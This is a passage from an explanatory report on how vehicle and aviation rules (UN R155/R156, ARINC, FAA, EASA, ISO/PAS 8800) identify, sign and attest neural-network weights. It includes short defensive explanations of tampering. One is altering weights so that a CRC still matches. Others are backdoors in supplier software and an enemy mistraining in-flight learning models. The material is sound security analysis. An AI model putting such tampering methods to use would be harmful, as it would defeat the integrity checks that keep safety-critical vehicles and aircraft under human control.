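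The regulation is less clear about whether the weights need their own entry in the register. One hash of the whole software package would detect altered weights, but a separate hash would let an inspector see which file had changed. The regulation also leaves a gap for networks that keep learning on the road, because it defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and a network that adjusts its own weights receives no package.

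A UN working group on AI is collecting definitions and examples of regulated safety systems that use AI. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group plans to submit a reference document in June 2027 to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these rules.

### The 01 series and the arguments over it

The World Forum adopted the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156, which changes the rules on software identification numbers, in November 2025. Forty-two parties voted for it and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. An early draft from April 2024, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have made the numbers mandatory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without them by 2028.

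UN amendments take effect unless enough parties object within six months (European Commission, 2025). Another amendment from the same session took effect on 4 June 2026, the date GlobalAutoRegs gives, so the 01 series probably took effect at about the same time. The original version remains in place, and in January 2026 experts submitted a supplement to it for a vote in June.

The numbers work only if the regulations on steering, braking and other systems are compatible with them. France presented a review of those regulations in February 2026. OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted that adding the numbers to each regulation would achieve much, and warned of circular references, with Regulation 156 and the steering regulation each referring to the other. France replied that the World Forum had asked for the work, though without setting a deadline (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*,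 2026).

In April France proposed changes to 15 regulations. A version covering 13 of them, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), went to the UN's expert group on automated vehicles in September. It would require manufacturers to tell testers which hardware and software affect a system's performance. It would also allow separate approvals for updated older cars and newly built ones, and let manufacturers extend an approval after production has ended. Such extensions matter in the lane-keeping example because the manufacturer may still be retraining the network years after it stops building the car.

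GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* would drop the changes to Regulation 155 and the proposed requirement that automated lane-keeping and driver-assistance systems meet the 01 series or a later version. The expert group asked for its amended text to return as an official document at the next session, so the proposal was still undecided after the September meeting.

The interpretation of the 01 series is also unsettled. According to a 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a number for every approval that a manufacturer assesses when it updates registered cars, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. The paper also proposes ending the duty to declare every change of software version. That would reduce paperwork, but an authority would learn less about a particular car from a number that covers several versions.

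The questions in GlobalAutoRegs' summaries also include whether manufacturers can make updates that affect an approval if the relevant regulation doesn't yet refer to the new number rules. If they can't, France's cross-references are more useful than OICA suggests. Another is whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the manufacturer's register. An inspector checking a car approved abroad may need that access to compare a hash.

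Germany raised a related problem after one authority certified a manufacturer's management system and another approved its vehicle. It proposed that the same authority do both. Britain objected that this would make things difficult for manufacturers that work with several authorities, but by May both countries had made a joint proposal with France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands on the authorities' role, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

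### When the rules apply

Adoption by the UN does not by itself oblige every manufacturer to comply. In the EU, Regulation 156 has applied in stages, which the British approval authority lists in Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*:

| From | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2022 | New types, if the manufacturer updates approved characteristics after registration |
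| 7 July 2024 | All new types |
| 7 July 2026 | New complete vehicles, if the manufacturer makes such updates |
| 7 July 2029 | New vehicles that several companies complete in stages |

These dates apply to vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. Small series and special-purpose vehicles follow a later timetable. Great Britain made Regulations 155 and 156 mandatory for new types of complete and base vehicles from 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

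### What Regulation 155 adds

Regulation 156 covers approved changes. Protection against attackers falls under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which requires manufacturers to identify a vehicle's critical elements, assess the risks to them and put proportionate protection in place. A lane-keeping network would probably count as critical, so the risk assessment should consider a forged update and an owner who opens the computer.

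Manufacturers must keep monitoring after the first owner registers the car. They must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy, and to keep data that investigators can use. They must deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days. A failed attestation would be a useful warning sign, although the monitoring requirements don't include attestation.

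The manufacturer is also responsible for risks from its suppliers. This matters if another company trains the lane-keeping network, because only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency advises manufacturers to pass security requirements on to suppliers whose parts could create a risk.

Regulation 155 also has a stronger sanction. If a manufacturer's cybersecurity certificate expires or an authority withdraws it, the affected vehicle types can lose their approval. Under the original Regulation 156, existing approvals remain valid when the update-management certificate expires.

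### ISO/PAS 8800 and the quality of the network

Neither regulation sets out how to train a safe network. The International Organization for Standardization came closer in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The specification covers safety requirements for AI components, the choice and quality of training data, testing, and monitoring after release. It extends older vehicle standards on faulty electronics and on systems that behave dangerously even when they work as designed.

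In the lane-keeping example, ISO/PAS 8800 would help the manufacturer decide whether the retraining data included enough wet roads and tight bends, and whether the car steered acceptably after retraining. Regulation 156 would then help the manufacturer record and distribute the retrained model. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, and following it wouldn't show that a particular car still had the weights the manufacturer tested.

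### Self-certification and country of origin in the United States

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. A manufacturer could therefore install the retrained lane-keeping network without asking an authority first, as long as the car still met the standards. The agency's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, and no federal safety standard requires a register like the one in Regulation 156.

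In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting software and hardware linked to China or Russia in connected passenger vehicles. It bans certain software for wireless communication and automated driving from model year 2027, and certain communication hardware from model year 2030. Companies have to file declarations that they comply.

The rule addresses the risk that a supplier under a foreign government's influence could build in hidden access. But a declaration of the developer's nationality doesn't identify the exact software in a particular car, and software from an approved country can still contain a backdoor. The rule's definition of automated driving also covers only systems that can perform the whole driving task, so it would usually exclude a lane-keeping network that assists the driver, wherever the developer trained the weights.

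## Aircraft: certified models loaded as controlled parts

Airlines treat software much as they treat a pump or a wheel. Each release has a part number, and a mechanic may install it only on an aircraft approved to carry it. This system is decades older than the rules for cars. A neural network can be loaded through it like any other software, but deciding whether to approve the network is harder.

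### From the supplier to the aircraft

Most of the rules for packing and loading aircraft software come from the ARINC standards, which airlines, aircraft makers and suppliers write together. ARINC 665 defines a loadable software part as a set of data files with a header file. The header contains the part number, the types of computer that can take the software, and codes for detecting damaged files. A typical delivery runs as follows:

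1. The supplier builds the approved release, divides it into files and writes the header.
2. If the aircraft maker's scheme uses digital signatures, the supplier or the aircraft maker signs the part. ARINC 835 gives guidance on such schemes, and ARINC 827 defines an electronic "crate" for sending parts over a network.
3. The airline verifies any signature, stores the part in its software library and confirms that the approval covers the particular aircraft.
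4. With the aircraft on the ground, a mechanic sends the part to the onboard computer from a data loader. ARINC 615A covers loading over the aircraft's Ethernet network. The computer should reject a part that doesn't list its hardware type or whose codes don't match.
5. The computer reports the part numbers it now holds. The mechanic compares them with the aircraft's approved configuration and signs the maintenance record.

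The part number reported in the last step is only a label, like a car's RXSWIN. An altered computer could still report it, so the step falls short of attestation.

### Accidental damage and deliberate changes

ARINC 665 uses cyclic redundancy checks, a 16-bit code for each file and a 32-bit code for the whole part. If a failing disk or a broken transfer scrambles the part at random, the chance that the 32-bit code still matches is

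1 ÷ 2³² ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion

The codes don't protect against an attacker, because calculating them requires no secret. Anyone who alters the weights can calculate the new code and write it into the header. An attacker who can't change the header could keep the old code valid by adjusting the lowest bits of a few dozen other weights, which would hardly affect the network's output.

Later versions of the standard also allow hashes such as SHA-256. A hash prevents only the second trick, while a digital signature prevents both.

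The safest arrangement is for the computer that runs the network to verify the signature itself. If the airline's library verifies it and the onboard computer checks only the codes, an intruder could alter the part on the maintenance laptop in between. Lockheed Martin's *The Fundamentals of Secure Aviation Design* (2025) lists overvaluing physical access controls and assuming that an air gap protects the aircraft among the pitfalls of secure design.

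### Why weights are harder to approve

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a category for data that changes what a program does without changing its code. A model's weights seem to fit this category, so they can have their own part number and be replaced separately from the inference program.

The standard's methods for showing that software is correct fit neural networks much less well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, then show that their tests have exercised all of it. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Every input also exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test image can give 100% coverage without proving much.

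### The FAA: fixed models, approved case by case

In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed once it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adjusting them. The FAA's first approvals are for learned models only.

The distinction between learned and learning models matters for attestation as well as for testing. A learned model stays the same throughout a release, so a verifier can check its hash against one reference value. If the model kept learning in service, its hash would change with the first adjustment, and the verifier could not tell from the hash whether the model had learned something or someone had tampered with it. A manufacturer can still retrain a learned model on the ground and submit the result as a new release.

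The roadmap contains principles rather than detailed rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, companies propose real projects, and the FAA records the agreed evidence for each in an issue paper. An early project came from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, for a function that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. It uses a compact neural network instead of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such a network can comply.

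Collins deliberately chose an easy case. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and the altitude function is level D because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. Its approval shows that the process can work, but is weak evidence that the same process would be enough for a network that helps land the aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

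### EASA: general requirements first

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general requirements for AI before it approves many applications. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed on 10 March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments and a second proposal was still to come.

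Until the specifications are final, EASA can apply special conditions to individual projects. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires applicants to meet each applicable objective in the agency's concept paper on machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several objectives that affect the weights:

- Training takes place on the ground, and the aircraft carries a fixed model under configuration control.
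- The developer documents every conversion between the trained model and the onboard one, and shows that none of them makes its behaviour worse.
- The onboard hardware and software stay consistent with those used for certification. Any change requires an impact analysis, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.
- Records connect the deployed model to its training run and its original data.

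At first, EASA will accept only networks that learned from labelled examples before entering service, and none at levels A or B. But in June it proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

EASA has been less specific about security. In a paper presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) suggests asking how developers protected their datasets and how operators will detect cyber threats after deployment, but it names no method such as attestation. Separate EU rules, known as Part-IS, require aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety. These rules have applied to design and production organisations since October 2025 and to airlines since February 2026 (Akyurek, 2026, *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*). Part-IS should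 make theft of a signing key less likely, but it does not specify how an aircraft should check its model's weights.

### The joint standard

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, so a company can use one set of software evidence in both the US and Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, want to do the same for machine learning with a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only levels C and D.

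| | FAA | EASA | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the aircraft's hardware | Evidence that the deployed system meets its requirements | Evidence that conversion did not make the model worse | Trained model's performance preserved, checked after integration |
| Configuration control | Fixed model under existing software rules | Fixed model with records back to the original data | Machine-learning steps linked to existing software and hardware standards |
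| Security | Existing aircraft security requirements | Part-IS, plus questions about data and monitoring | Separate report, also a draft |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and has too little on the finished product. It wants measurements of the deployed system, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This is reasonable, because integrity checks protect the deployed file. Development records are still necessary, since no set of test images can include every runway in all weather, and the training records can show which conditions the developer left out.

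### A runway detector on a new accelerator

A certified network might find the corners of a runway in a camera image to help the pilot judge the aircraft's position during the approach. AIN (2024) describes such a system from the company Daedalean, which also worked with EASA on *CoDANN II* (2021), a study of how to move a network from the training computer to the aircraft without losing its tested properties.

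The manufacturer now wants to replace the original processor with a faster accelerator. It keeps the trained 32-bit weights and compiles them again for the new chip. The new version rounds differently, which slightly moves the corners it reports. The effect on the aircraft's estimated sideways position is roughly

position error = distance to runway × error in pixels ÷ focal length in pixels

Suppose a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the aircraft is 3,000 metres from the runway and the permitted error is 5 metres. If the old version was wrong by at most three pixels, its largest error was 4.5 metres. One more pixel of error in the new version raises this to 6 metres, so it fails even without any retraining.

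The impact analysis would probably divide the evidence like this:

| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Training data and training records | Keep |
| Test results for the 32-bit model | Keep as the standard for comparison |
| Evidence that conversion preserves behaviour | Repeat |
| Accuracy and robustness on independent images | Repeat on the new chip |
| Longest processing time and memory use | Repeat |
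| Reliability of the hardware, including heat and cold | Produce for the new chip |
| Safety and security assessments | Review for new kinds of failure and attack |
| Integration and flight tests | Repeat where the analysis finds an effect |

The hash of the 32-bit model stays the same. The compiled network, the inference program, the driver and the chip's firmware all get new reference values. The part needs a new number, new integrity codes, a new signature and a header that names the new hardware. The label list and the settings keep their hashes unless the manufacturer changes them, for instance by raising the confidence threshold to compensate for the extra error.

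During the changeover, some aircraft will have the old chip and some the new one, so both compiled files will be valid somewhere in the fleet. A verifier that accepts either hash on any aircraft would miss a file loaded on the wrong chip. The verifier has to check the hash together with the identity of the hardware.

If the new accelerator is a graphics processor, some of this evidence will be hard to obtain. Flaherty reports in *Getting to trust AI* that current aircraft networks need 2 to 5 trillion operations a second per camera, which makes graphics processors attractive. But one such processor has 650 KB of microcode, the chip's internal control program, which the maker treats as a trade secret. Manufacturers may also fix drivers without announcing it. A hash can show that the microcode or driver has changed, but not whether the change affects the runway detector.

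Two chips sold as the same product can run at different speeds, because manufacturers disable faulty areas and data takes another route around them. Timing results from one test board may not hold for the whole fleet. Flaherty reports that the current advice is to use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the developer configures, because developers can trace the code in them more easily. New graphics processor designs appear about every 18 months, so an aircraft that flies for 25 years would outlast about 16 generations. Buying enough spare chips at the start may cost less than recertifying the network each time the chip changes.

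### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force owns a common architecture, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which separates the software that plans and carries out the mission from the aircraft. In February 2026, the Air Force announced it was testing the architecture with mission software from Collins on the YFQ-42A and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A.

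The Air Force wants to be able to replace one company's software without replacing the aircraft, which gives it more choice of suppliers and makes updates easier. But a common interface ensures only that the programs can exchange messages. A mission program tested on one jet might command turns that are too tight for another, or miscalculate how much fuel the other jet needs to get home. The combination could be unsafe even if each program has a valid signature.

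The number of combinations grows quickly. Two airframes, each with two approved releases of its flight software, and three mission programs with four releases each would give

2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations

The Air Force would not need to test and approve all 48 combinations, but the aircraft would need a record of the approved ones. A signed list could name each permitted set of airframe, flight software, mission software and weights, just as a signed manifest keeps a detector's weights with the right labels. Before take-off, the verifier would compare the whole set with the list. A new release of one mission program would add at most four combinations to test, one for each pairing of airframe and flight software release.

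An airliner needs the same kind of check, but its manufacturer controls the design and usually changes it slowly. Several companies may release updates for a collaborative combat aircraft at different times, so the Air Force or a contractor has to be responsible for the combination.

### Freezing models or updating them quickly

Fixed weights keep test results and reference values valid, and they let investigators run the same network again after an accident. If each aircraft learned in flight, a fleet of 100 could soon have 100 different models, none of them tested in its current form. An enemy could also try to mistrain the models by showing them misleading targets.

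But a frozen model can become dangerous if its surroundings change. An airline can usually switch off an advisory runway detector and let the pilots land without it. A combat aircraft may be of little use without its mission software, and it may face a new decoy or form of jamming within weeks. Waiting a year for perfect evidence could then be riskier than flying a new model after a shorter test.

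The better compromise is to freeze each release but release more often. Engineers can automate the tests, rerun only those a change affects, and keep the previous release approved in case the new one fails. They can also leave the flight software and a simple fallback controller unchanged, so that a mistake in the mission model is less likely to cause a crash. The FAA's roadmap supports gaining experience first in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, though armed drones are not low-risk.

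Faster testing can greatly increase the time aircraft have an up-to-date model. Suppose an enemy changes its jamming every 30 days and the Air Force can retrain its model almost immediately. If approval takes 20 days, the aircraft have an up-to-date model for only 10 days in every 30. Cutting approval to 10 days would double that to 20, without any aircraft flying with untested weights.
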